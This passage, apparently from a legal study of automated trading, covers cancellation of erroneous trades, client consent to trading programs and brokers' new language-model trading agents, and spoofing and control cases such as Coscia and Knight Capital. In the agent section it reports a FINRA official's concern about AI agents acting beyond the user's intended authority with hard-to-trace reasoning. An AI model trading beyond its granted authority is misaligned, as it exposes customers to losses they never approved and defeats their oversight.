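The third case is new. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major US exchanges were due to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026. They had asked the SEC in May to approve temporary overnight price bands, proposed in Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). The bands would generally be 20% above and below two earlier prices, and at least $3 away for a share that closed at $1 or more. Two days before the launch, an NYSE executive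 said that the exchange's overnight session would have 20% price limits, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026).

If both earlier prices were $10.00, the proposed bands would allow trades up to $13.00, so the program could pay $12.40 at 11 p.m. The trade might still be cancelled, because NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of NYSE, has extended its after-hours reviews to the night, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours* (2026). The gap between the highest price the bands allow and the price at which a trade can be cancelled is wider for expensive shares. A $100 share could trade at up to $120, but a purchase at $106 or more could be clearly erroneous. Traders at night therefore face an uncertainty that the exchanges had removed from daytime trading four years earlier, since a trade inside the bands may still be cancelled.

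### Who may complain, and who decides

Only a member of the exchange can ask for a review, so an investor has to go through a broker. At Nasdaq, the member must ask within 30 minutes of the trade. An official may accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade if the price was off by more than three times the threshold (above $16.00 in the example) or set a new high or low for the past year. The official usually decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and must decide before the next day's trading starts at 9:30 a.m.

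The 30-minute deadline limits how much a firm can gain by waiting to see whether a bad trade turns out well. A share that typically moves 2% in a trading day typically moves about 0.55% in 30 minutes. Nasdaq also charges $250 for each failed complaint after the first two in a month.

Senior officials can act without a complaint, normally within 30 minutes of detecting the trade. In extraordinary circumstances, they have until trading starts the next day. That power matters when programs trade while their owners are asleep. Boonen did not contact Quoine until the morning after B2C2's trades, by which time a 60-minute deadline would have passed.

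A firm can appeal an exchange's decision. NYSE's *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC* sets a deadline of 30 minutes after the firm learns of the decision. The exchange's chief regulatory officer and representatives of two uninvolved member firms hear the appeal. If they uphold the decision, the firm pays $500. Firms usually cannot appeal when several exchanges have ruled together, because a quick final answer matters more when thousands of trades are in doubt.

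FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers off-exchange trades and uses the same thresholds. FINRA generally follows the exchanges' rulings. If exchanges disagree about similar trades, it leaves the off-exchange trade in place.

### How Eurex does it

Eurex gives firms more time to apply, but those that use it must have suffered a minimum loss. Under the trading conditions published by Eurex (2025), only the firm disadvantaged by the price may apply to cancel, and the price must differ from a reference price by more than the "mistrade range", which the exchange's Management Board sets. The firm can apply up to three hours after the trade, but the minimum loss is required only if it applies after the first 30 minutes. In either case, it must apply within 30 minutes of the end of that day's trading.

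Eurex's Management Board decides whether to cancel a trade. To keep trading orderly or to correct an error in Eurex's own system, it can cancel trades even without an application. Eurex Deutschland is a public-law institution, so a firm would normally challenge a decision under German administrative law.

For some options trades made in an auction, the firm that benefited can ask Eurex to correct the price instead of cancelling the trade. This is a sensible compromise when both sides wanted to trade and only the price was wrong. In the US example, the same approach might let the buyer keep 1,000 shares at a price near $10.

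Eurex also tries to prevent such trades. A Eurex presentation (2026) describes a limit on how far a market order can push the price. For Euro Stoxx 50 futures, a market order to buy stops matching once the price would be more than ten points above the best bid. A similar limit at Quoine could have stopped the forced purchases long before the price reached 10 BTC.

### Which trades did exchanges cancel in 2010 and 2012?

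After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, firms filed many requests to cancel trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. The exchanges and FINRA agreed that evening to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at 2:40.

Under the 60% cut-off, an investor who sold a $30 share for $12.00 got it back, while one who sold for $12.01 lost almost $18. Nobody could have known during the crash where the exchanges would set the cut-off. When SEC and CFTC staff later interviewed traders, many complained about the figure and the opaque way the exchanges had chosen it. The staff also found that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to keep buying and selling during a crash, when their trading is most needed.

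The exchanges responded by setting the threshold in advance. A proposal that the SEC published in June 2010 called for replacing the old rule's paragraph on "Unusual Circumstances and Joint Market Rulings" with a rule for events involving 20 or more securities. The SEC approved the new rules that September, with a 30% threshold for such events.

Two years later, Knight Capital's fault affected more than 150 stocks, but exchanges applied that threshold and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. Knight asked the SEC to allow more cancellations, but the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, refused.

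Most of Knight's trades stood because the router had bought and sold at prices close to the market at the time, and few of the stocks moved by as much as 30%. The rule also allowed a smaller proportion of the trades to be cancelled because the fault was so widespread. The threshold would have been 10% for an error in a single $20 share, but it rose to 30% for errors in 20 or more stocks.

That seems backwards from Knight's point of view, but it makes more sense for everyone else. Thousands of traders had dealt with Knight that morning, and many had already traded again, assuming they owned the shares or had sold them.

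### Why exchanges cancel so little

Suppose a market maker's program sells the 1,000 shares at $12.40. To avoid owing shares, it immediately buys 1,000 from another trader at $11.90, and the market maker expects to make $500. Nasdaq then voids the sale, but the purchase stands. The market maker holds shares that cost $11.90 each and are worth about $10, so it has lost $1,900 because of somebody else's mistake.

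Cancelling a trade causes similar trouble when the buyer has already resold the share. During the 2010 crash, a trader could have bought a $30 share at $11 and sold it at $20 as the price recovered. The exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then have had to buy another share to deliver, probably at about $30, and would have lost $10 instead of making $9.

Wide thresholds limit this damage because fewer trades are in doubt. They also give firms a reason to test their programs, since Knight would have had less to fear from a faulty router if it could have returned the shares. But the power to cancel trades discourages traders from posting absurd prices and waiting for a broken program to accept them. After hours, an offer 250 times above the market price would be almost worthless to the seller because the buyer could have the trade cancelled, though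 an offer 19% above the market price might still make a profit.

Any numerical threshold is arbitrary, in that $11.99 is hardly different from $12.00, but this is acceptable if traders know the number beforehand. Choosing a threshold after the event is worse, because the people choosing it can see who will win and lose. The current rules still give exchanges some discretion after an event involving 20 or more securities, when they choose which period to review and which earlier price to measure from. Since 2022, this discretion has mattered mainly outside normal trading hours.

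Crypto exchanges have often had more freedom. In March 2025, a trader's positions in a token called JELLY threatened to cause heavy losses for a backstop fund on the exchange Hyperliquid. The exchange's validators, who run its network, voted to remove the contract and closed every position at $0.0095, far below the token's market price. The fund made a small profit, and critics accused the exchange of rewriting a losing trade. In October 2025, some tokens that customers had pledged as collateral fell much further on Binance than elsewhere, and Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. Compensation leaves completed trades in place, so it doesn't undo anyone's hedge, but it requires an exchange with enough money and a reason to pay.

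### Agreeing to cancellation in advance

An exchange's rules bind its members to trades that no person approved, but they also let an official cancel some of those trades. A firm agrees to both when it joins. The market maker in the example did nothing wrong and may object strongly to losing its sale, but it accepted this risk, and the cancellation rule also protects it when its own program fails.

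This kind of consent also has to cover future rule changes. NYSE's 2022 change took effect when the exchange filed it with the SEC, and members did not each have to agree again. NYSE had to file the new text and the SEC published it, so members had better notice than Quoine gave its users.

Article 8(2) of the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting preserves rules like these. An exchange could therefore cancel a trade under its own rules even if the trade does not meet the Model Law's test for unexpected actions.

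The harder case is a trade that the exchange refuses to cancel. Suppose the program paid $11.99, the buyer could not reasonably have expected this, and somebody at the selling firm realised it at once. Article 8 might then release the buyer. The seller would reply, as B2C2 could, that the parties had agreed otherwise, here by joining an exchange on which a trade at that price stands. The buyer could answer that the exchange's rules only limit what its officials may do. NYSE's rules give that answer some support, because under them an official's ruling does not affect the parties' right to go to arbitration. But the seller has the better argument if it has already traded again, relying on the threshold.

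## What must a client agree to when a program trades the client's money?

Most investors are not members of an exchange, so they give orders to a broker or hand their savings to a manager. If a program then makes a bad purchase for an investor, the seller can usually hold the investor to it. Investors' main protection is a separate set of rules on what a firm may do with a client's money.

In an ordinary account, the client decides on each trade, while in a discretionary account, the client gives the firm a general authority, called a mandate, to choose the trades. Regulators drew this distinction with human brokers in mind.

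### Written authority, and the exception for time and price

In the US, FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* lets a broker use discretion only if the customer has first given written authority to one or more named individuals and the firm has accepted the account in writing. A designated person at the firm, rather than the customer, must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, though this approval can come after the order has gone out. That person must also review the account often, looking for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's means.

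As an exception, the broker needs no written authority to choose the time and price of a purchase if the customer has ordered a definite amount of a specified security.

| Client's instruction | What the broker chooses | Written authority needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy 50,000 shares of this company today, at no more than $10.50" | Time and price | No |
| "Buy $500,000 of bank shares" | Which banks, and how much of each | Yes |
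| "Keep my savings invested at moderate risk" | Everything | Yes |

This freedom expires at the end of the business day unless the customer signs and dates an instruction to extend it. Institutions can leave such orders open for longer.

In the EU, MiFID II uses the term "portfolio management" for managing a client's investments at the firm's discretion. Before providing this service, a firm must check that it suits the client by asking about her knowledge and experience, her finances and ability to bear losses, and her goals and tolerance for risk. A firm that only carries out a client's orders has a lighter duty, and for simple products it may not have to check at all.

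European regulators have already applied this distinction to automated trading. In copy trading, a customer picks another trader and a platform repeats that trader's purchases in the customer's account. The FCA's *Copy trading* page endorses ESMA's view that this is the automatic execution of trade signals. According to the trade news site LeapRate, a platform that executes the signals automatically is managing a portfolio, even if the customer has set how much to invest or how much to lose, but not if the customer must act before each trade. ESMA kept to this approach in a 2023 briefing. *ESMA Issues Copy Trading Supervisory Guidance* (Lambert, 2023) summarises the briefing as treating every copy trading service as either portfolio management or investment advice.

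Setting limits therefore does not make a program's trades the customer's own decisions. That seems right, since a customer who agrees to lose no more than $500 has not chosen what to buy.

### A broker's execution program

The pension fund from the earlier examples chose the share, the quantity, the deadline and the highest price. The broker's TWAP program chooses only how to divide the order, when to buy and at what price. In the US, that fits the exception, so the fund does not need a discretionary account. ESMA would still call this algorithmic trading, but that definition determines whether the broker must control its program, not whether the broker has taken over the client's decision.

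Under MiFID II, a broker must explain its policy for executing orders and obtain the client's consent to it in advance, but one policy can cover years of orders. The fund does not have to approve the program itself. It can withdraw the order at any time. If it withdraws after two of the five hours, it keeps the roughly 20,000 shares already bought and the program buys no more.

A broker that trades by algorithm still owes its client best execution, which in the EU means taking "all sufficient steps" to get the best result on price, cost, speed and similar factors. A client who can't judge the algorithm can at least compare the average price she paid with the market's average over the same period.

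### An automated portfolio service

An automated portfolio service, often called a robo-adviser, uses a client's answers about her finances and goals to choose a mix of funds, then rebalances it as prices move. The client approves the strategy, the level of risk and the fees.

In the EU, using a program to trade a client's money is portfolio management. Under an EU regulation that supplements MiFID II, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for suitability. The firm must also tell a retail client by the end of the day if her portfolio has lost 10% since the start of the reporting period, but she does not learn from this notice which trades led to the loss.

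In the US, the firm is usually a registered investment adviser, which owes the client fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that an adviser may breach the duty of care by blindly following an AI's suggestions, and that a firm must be able to explain why its program chose an investment. This is hard to do when the program is a large statistical model.

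The client must also know that a program is making the decisions. Debevoise describes the SEC's case against the investment firm BlueCrest Capital, which had an algorithm manage a significant part of its clients' assets. The algorithm did worse than the firm's human traders. BlueCrest had mentioned its "quantitative strategies" to clients only in general terms, and the SEC faulted it for not disclosing the algorithm's risks and limitations, such as delayed trades. The clients' agreement to let BlueCrest invest for them was not enough, because the firm had withheld information so relevant to their decision.

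A client can end the mandate and stop future trades, but she still owns whatever the program bought, and selling it may cost her money or create a tax bill.

### An agent in the customer's own account

In 2026, several US brokers began letting customers connect language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks from plain-English instructions. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists the first of these services as Public's on 31 March, Robinhood's on 27 May and Coinbase's on 11 June. In late September, Robinhood began offering simpler agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

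By then, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for the earlier version, and agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure presumably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades.

Robinhood's terms give the customer almost all of the responsibility. Its *Agentic Trading overview* describes the account as self-directed and says the customer assumes "all risk" for the agent's trades. The agent can read data from all of the customer's accounts but can trade in only one. *Trading with your agent* adds that "all investment decisions are yours", even though the customer can tell an agent to trade without confirmation. According to *Put institutional power to work*, opening the account authorises third-party agents to trade, and Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit"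 them.

The same group also sells managed portfolios through a registered adviser. That adviser owes a duty to choose well to customers who let it pick their shares, but no firm owes that duty to customers who let an agent do it instead.

Robinhood has offered different levels of approval. Its *Cortex Agreement* covers an assistant that fills in an order for the customer to confirm. An undated *AI Agent Agreement*, which Robinhood wrote for employees testing the in-app agent before its release, describes a setting called Trade Approvals. The terms for customers may differ.

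| Tool | Does the customer approve each trade? |
|---|---|
| Cortex assistant | Always, by tapping a button after reviewing the price, quantity, order type and fees |
| Third-party agent | Not if the customer has told it to act without asking |
| In-app agent, under the test agreement | Only while Trade Approvals is on |

Under the test agreement, an employee could also set automations to run as often as once a minute. One that bought $100 of shares each time would spend $39,000 in a normal US trading day of 390 minutes, if the account held that much. Pausing it would stop new orders but not cancel those already submitted. The agreement also warned testers that they might not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear before a trade, "whether or not" the law required Robinhood to show them. Robinhood disclaimed liability for this as far as the law allowed.

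Finder lists approvals as on by default for Robinhood's in-app agents, while Roberts says users can opt for them. The difference matters because many people never change a default.

Most retail customers can practically approve each trade, since someone who buys a few shares a week loses very little by waiting half a minute. Most who switch off approval do so for convenience. Debevoise expects people to struggle to review AI recommendations before rivals exploit the same opportunity, which may be true of strategies that depend on news.

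### Is the agent giving advice?

The legal requirements depend heavily on whether anyone besides the customer makes a recommendation or exercises discretion. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. Without a recommendation, that duty does not arise. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), it is unresolved whether a fully autonomous system gives "investment advice" under US law.

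According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not advice, and that an agent's suggestions and actions are like those of the internet or a friend. The comparison works for suggestions but is much weaker for actions. A friend who trades in someone's account while she sleeps is managing her money, and he may have to register as an adviser if he is paid for it.

The table of instructions above offers a better test. "Buy $200 of Ford stock", one of the commands Roberts mentions, names the security and the amount, so the agent only carries out an order. Robinhood also invites customers to run an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities. A human broker who accepted that instruction would need written authority and a supervisor to review the trades. If the customer built the agent and connected it herself, it is fair to say she directs it. It is harder for the broker to claim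 it has no part in the trading when it supplies the agent, chooses the available models and builds the tools they use.

Even then, FINRA's rule does not fit, because it requires authority for a "stated individual" and a program is not one. In the EU or UK, a broker that hosted such an agent would have trouble distinguishing its service from copy trading, which counts as portfolio management when trades execute automatically. A broker that only received orders from a customer's own software would have a stronger case that it was not managing a portfolio.

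### What regulators have told firms and customers

FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) warns customers about an older version of the problem, in which a third party sends trading instructions directly to the customer's brokerage account. Registered providers must put the client's interests first, but unregistered ones may not, and a customer can lose a lot of money before learning of any trades. FINRA advises people to monitor their accounts even when the provider is registered.

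In January 2026, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that firms were exploring several types of AI agents, including agents that execute trades. Among the risks, he listed agents that act beyond the user's intended authority and agents whose reasoning is hard to trace. The article created no new rules, and he stressed that existing rules apply whatever the technology.

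FINRA's report for 2027 goes further. Its suggestions for firms, as described in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), include keeping AI agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging what they do, and making clear who can shut them down. Firms don't have to follow these suggestions, but it is odd for a regulator to suggest keeping agents away from trading systems while brokers invite millions of customers to connect them.

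The SEC's position is less clear. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress sent its chairman 13 questions. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, when an agent's developer must register, and whether the SEC had required or recommended spending limits or trade approval. They also pointed out that a model may lack information about a customer's finances or tolerance for risk, which a suitability check is supposed to establish. In October, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

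In July 2026, Britain's FCA published a review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* reports that the review cites research showing that about 20% of UK consumers, or 11 million adults, are likely to use AI that acts autonomously within limits they set. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review says consumers must be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", and it suggests separate digital identities for the person and the agent, so that a firm can tell who is acting for whom. In his foreword to *The Mills Review*, Mills says regulators should not rush to write rules. But the FCA plans to reconsider, within three to six months of the review, which activities it regulates, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

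### Does GDPR Article 22 apply?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

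The article almost certainly doesn't cover the execution program. A pension fund is not a natural person, and even when the client is an individual, the program uses market data, not information about the client, to decide when to buy 167 shares.

The automated portfolio service is the most likely to fall under the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions. Its program uses a client's age, income and answers about risk to decide how to invest her savings, which could affect her for decades. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, a risk score that determines a client's portfolio might count even if an employee formally approves the portfolio. Even so, the firm could usually rely on the contract or her consent to make such a decision. She could then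 ask a person to reconsider her classification as a "cautious" investor, but she would gain no right to approve each trade.

The article is a poor fit for an agent that a customer runs herself, because it protects people from automated decisions made by others. If a company runs the agent and tailors its trades to her data, the case is closer to the portfolio service. A forced sale of a customer's collateral, like the forced purchases at Quoine, might also fall under the article, since a program examines her debts and acts against her wishes, but the contract would probably permit that too.

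Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a looser rule, which helps clients there even less.

### Can consent be informed if the client cannot assess the program?

Consent is informed when a person understands what she is agreeing to well enough to decide sensibly. Few clients could assess a trading program even if they had its code. They can't rely on its results either, because it takes about 10,000 trades, as calculated earlier, to distinguish a program that wins 51% of the time from one that wins 50%. At five trades a week, that is 38 years. Debevoise mentions a Reddit user whose ChatGPT-run portfolio was at first nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500 index but about 24% behind it by week 12.

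One reply is that clients have never been able to assess human fund managers very well, and nobody thinks this makes every mandate invalid. A client who doesn't understand how the manager picks shares can still understand how much money is at stake, what the service costs and how to stop it.

That reply is good for a limit on losses, but less so for the cost of trading. Suppose a customer gives an agent $5,000 and no power to borrow. She knows that she cannot lose more than $5,000. The agent then buys shares at $10.02 every morning and sells them at $10.00 every afternoon, paying the two-cent spread each day. Even if the market price never moves and the broker charges no commission, after 250 trading days she has

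$5,000 × (10.00/10.02)²⁵⁰ ≈ $3,030

She has lost almost 40% through trades that would each have looked harmless on an approval screen. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts forbids brokers from trading excessively like this and requires the firm to watch for it. If the law treats the agent as the customer's own tool, she has to notice the excessive trading herself.

The comparison with a fund manager also leaves out the manager's duties. A client can reasonably trust a manager she cannot assess because he must act in her interest and check that the strategy suits her, and she can sue if he doesn't. The terms for self-directed agents remove most of that protection and rely on her consent, although she understands the agent no better than she would the manager. A general mandate can be sufficient consent when a firm remains responsible for how it uses the mandate. Without such a firm, giving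 the mandate is closer to agreeing to a gamble, which people are free to do if they know it is one.

Consent can also weaken over time. The Mills Review warns that people who delegate to agents may stop challenging decisions made for them, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. A customer who switches off approvals in January may not be thinking about the agent by June, but it will still have her authority to trade. FINRA's exception for time and price discretion lapses at the end of the day unless the customer has agreed otherwise in a signed document. Brokers could likewise make an agent's authority lapse after a month, and show the customer what it had traded and what that had cost before she renewed it. Some customers would renew without reading, but a forgotten agent would at least stop trading.

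## Who is responsible when a program's trades break market rules?

A client can authorise a program to trade with her money, but not to break the rules that protect other traders. Some of those rules depend on what a person intended or knew, which is hard to establish when a program sent the order and nobody saw it. Courts have inferred intent from the program's design. Regulators have also punished firms for poor controls without showing that anyone meant to do harm.

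### Intent shown by design

The US Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010. The statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must already have that intent when placing the order. Cancelling because the price has since moved is legal, and market makers do so routinely.

In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs, which Coscia then used for about ten weeks. Writing for a US federal appeals court, Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of trading in copper futures that took about two-thirds of a second:

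| Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 5 contracts at 32755, above the market | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | Demand looks strong, and Coscia sells his 5 contracts |
| Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts at 32770, then 32765 | Supply looks plentiful, and Coscia buys 5 contracts back |

The prices are in hundredths of a cent per pound. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so Coscia made $12.50 a contract, or $62.50 on five contracts. The programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times in various futures, placing more than 450,000 large orders, and he made $1.4 million.

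Coscia would have taken a big risk if other traders had filled the large orders, which at times exposed him to as much as $50 million. The programs therefore cancelled them in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- another trader had filled part of a large order
- other traders had filled the whole of the small order

The last of these is the most revealing, because a trader who really wants to sell 184 contracts has no reason to stop when he has just bought five. The other two are more ambiguous, since an honest market maker might also withdraw a quote after a short time or a partial fill.

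Park testified that Coscia had asked for something like a "decoy" to "pump" the market, which Park understood to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. Coscia said he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. When lawyers asked him why only the large orders had settings to avoid being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

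The trading records supported Park's account:

| Share of orders filled | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

In Chicago, Coscia's small orders were about 445 times as likely to be filled as his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

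A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The appeal court replied that legitimate orders are meant to trade under some conditions. For example, a fill-or-kill order trades if the exchange can fill all of it immediately. Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid trading. The judges accepted that no single piece of evidence proved his intent, but held that the cancellation settings, Park's testimony and the trading records together were more than enough.

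The court was right not to rely on the cancellation rate alone. High-speed traders in Osaka also send huge numbers of orders that never trade, mostly because the exchange cannot match them immediately. An Intercontinental Exchange official made a more useful comparison, testifying that traders normally use orders of roughly the same size, with one cancellation rate, whereas Coscia used two sizes with completely different rates.

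The prosecution did not have to show that Coscia had thought about any particular order. He had decided in advance that the programs would cancel their large orders, and that decision covered each one. The majority in *Quoine* also looked at what a programmer had in mind when he wrote the code, but in that case his state of mind helped his company because he had not foreseen the other side's mistake.

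### Is the programmer responsible too?

Coscia both ordered the programs and traded with them. The case of Jitesh Thakkar was harder because he only supplied the software.

Jitesh Thakkar founded Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois company that wrote a program for Navinder Sarao, the London trader who had spoofed the market on the day of the 2010 flash crash. The program played no part in that crash; the alleged conspiracy began in October 2011, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

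The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), from a later civil case, describes the program's "Back-of-Book" function. If a trader increased the size of an order, the exchange moved it to the back of the queue at that price. Suppose Sarao offered 500 contracts and other traders then offered 100 at the same price. The function could reduce his order to 499 and raise it back to 500. The order book would still show 600 contracts for sale, but a buyer would now have to take the other 100 before reaching his. If anyone filled part of Sarao's order, the function immediately cancelled the rest.

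Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he replied that he had never met Sarao in person and that Sarao had said only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the book. Sarao paid Edge $24,200 for the software and gave it no share of his profits. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* describes another defence argument, that traders could use the program legitimately, for example to create "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that did not offer them.

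That explanation accounts for cancelling an order after a partial fill, but not for repeatedly sending the order to the back of the queue, since a trader who wants to buy or sell has good reason to keep her place.

But the case against Thakkar also depended on what he knew. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence that he and Sarao had made an agreement. The jury then split 10–2 in his favour on the spoofing counts, and the government dropped the case in April 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

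The CFTC did better with a civil case against the company. In the 2020 consent order, the court found that Edge had known what Sarao planned to do. Its employees had watched him place orders in a simulation, and they wrote in the specification that he "doesn't want to be hit" on certain orders. Edge gave up its $24,200 fee and paid a penalty of twice that amount. The order also barred it for two years from programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets.

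The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) called this a "case of first impression", meaning that no court had decided the question before. It is a weak precedent because Edge settled without admitting or denying the findings. Rosen (2020) reported that the CFTC also agreed in the settlement to permanently drop its claims against Thakkar himself.

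Prosecutors never charged Park, though Coscia had told him he wanted a decoy. They later said this was because Park had not known Coscia intended any wrongdoing, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago*. The contrast with Thakkar's case is uncomfortable, because Park's programs contained the whole scheme, including the small orders that made the money. Edge's function handled only the large orders, and Sarao placed the profitable ones on the other side himself. A program's design can show its purpose, but it is weaker evidence of what each person who worked on it understood.

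### Liability for poor controls

Nobody at Knight Capital meant its router to flood the market in August 2012, so a case based on intent would have failed. The SEC instead relied mainly on the market access rule and found several violations:

- Knight had no adequate check on orders between the router and the exchanges. It had a price cap of 9.5% on some orders, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the fault, because customers had sent them before the market opened.
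- Knight had not linked its capital limits to anything that could block an order.
- Its written description of its controls was incomplete, and its reviews had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
- Its chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

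The SEC said Knight's violations had begun by July 2011, more than a year before the trading loss. So Knight would have broken the rule even if its technician had copied the new code to all eight servers and the firm had lost nothing.

The router also sold shares that Knight did not own. US rules require brokers to mark such orders as short sales and to arrange beforehand to borrow the shares, or have good grounds to think they can. Knight did neither. The SEC called all these violations "willful", which in US securities law means that a person knows what he is doing, even if he does not know it is against the rules. The term fits the missing controls, because Knight chose to run the router without them, but it is harder to apply to the short sales, which nobody at Knight knew the router was making. Knight settled, so no court decided whether a firm can willfully mislabel an order it does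 not know about.

In addition to the $12 million penalty, the SEC censured Knight and made it hire an independent consultant to review how the firm developed and installed software, set its capital limits and responded to incidents.

US futures regulators can take a similar approach. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, notes that many of the CFTC's civil claims require proof of a guilty state of mind. He also applies a rule requiring registered firms to supervise their staff to automated trading. A claim under that rule needs no proof that anybody intended to manipulate prices, but it would not have worked against Edge, which never registered with the CFTC.

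### The EU's Market Abuse Regulation

EU regulators can punish spoofing without proving intent. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The article expressly covers algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, including those that overload an exchange's systems or make genuine orders harder to identify. A trader has a defence if she shows she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

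Under this definition, a firm could in principle commit manipulation in the EU by accident. Coscia's large orders would fit it whatever his intent. Knight's might too, because its router made demand for some shares look enormous, and a software fault is hardly a legitimate reason for an order.

Regulators do not usually treat accidents as manipulation. Citigroup's mistaken sales in 2022 pushed down share prices across Europe, but the British regulators, whose law has kept the same definition of manipulation, fined the firm for weak controls instead. That charge seems fairer because it describes what the firm did wrong. Intent still matters in criminal cases, because a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

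When a firm manipulates the market, Article 12 also applies to the people who took part in the decision to do so. For an automated strategy, those people could include whoever approved the program or chose its settings, even if they never saw an order.

### Automation as an excuse

Coscia came close to blaming the software when he answered that his program was simply written that way. Article 10 of the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting would prevent a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL says in its guide that this covers breaches of contract as well as breaches of regulation, such as data protection or consumer law.

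The drafters had considered going further and requiring whoever operated the system to make sure it complied with the law. They dropped the idea when they turned their attention to the parties to the contract, because the operator may not be one of them.

Article 10 does not create a new offence. If a rule prohibits only intentional conduct, a prosecutor must still find a person who had that intention. A firm could deny the offence by saying that nobody there intended it, but it could not argue that the rule does not apply because a computer made the trades. US courts and regulators reached the same result in *Coscia* and Knight without Article 10. The article also lets countries make exceptions by law.

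### Does any standard of fault work?

Yadav (2016) argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that none of the usual legal standards fits automated trading well. She reasons that firms must write their programs before they know what the market will do, so some errors are unavoidable, and connected markets can spread them within seconds.

She accepts that an intent test works for familiar kinds of manipulation, because programs and trading records provide good evidence. It works less well when a firm follows a lawful strategy in a disruptive way. A market maker might send and cancel thousands of orders to learn about other traders' plans. This can raise everyone's costs, but if most firms do it for ordinary commercial reasons, a prosecutor will struggle to call it deceit. Investigations can also be slow. The SEC settled its first fraud case against a high-frequency firm, Athena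 Capital Research, in 2014, about five years after the trading.

Under a negligence standard, a firm is liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Yadav objects that a careful firm can still cause a crash and owe nothing. If regulators demanded much more care, firms might take bigger risks to recover the cost, and regulators could not pursue every breach.

Strict liability would make the firm pay for the harm however careful it had been. Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy maker that expects 5% of its toys to be defective and can set money aside for the claims. A trading firm cannot estimate its errors in this way, and the damage may be more than it could pay.

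Suppose that a firm is worth $100 million. A riskier program would earn it an extra $5 million a year but has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is

1% × $2 billion = $20 million a year

so the program is a bad idea overall. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

1% × $100 million = $1 million a year

and it gains by running the program even under strict liability.

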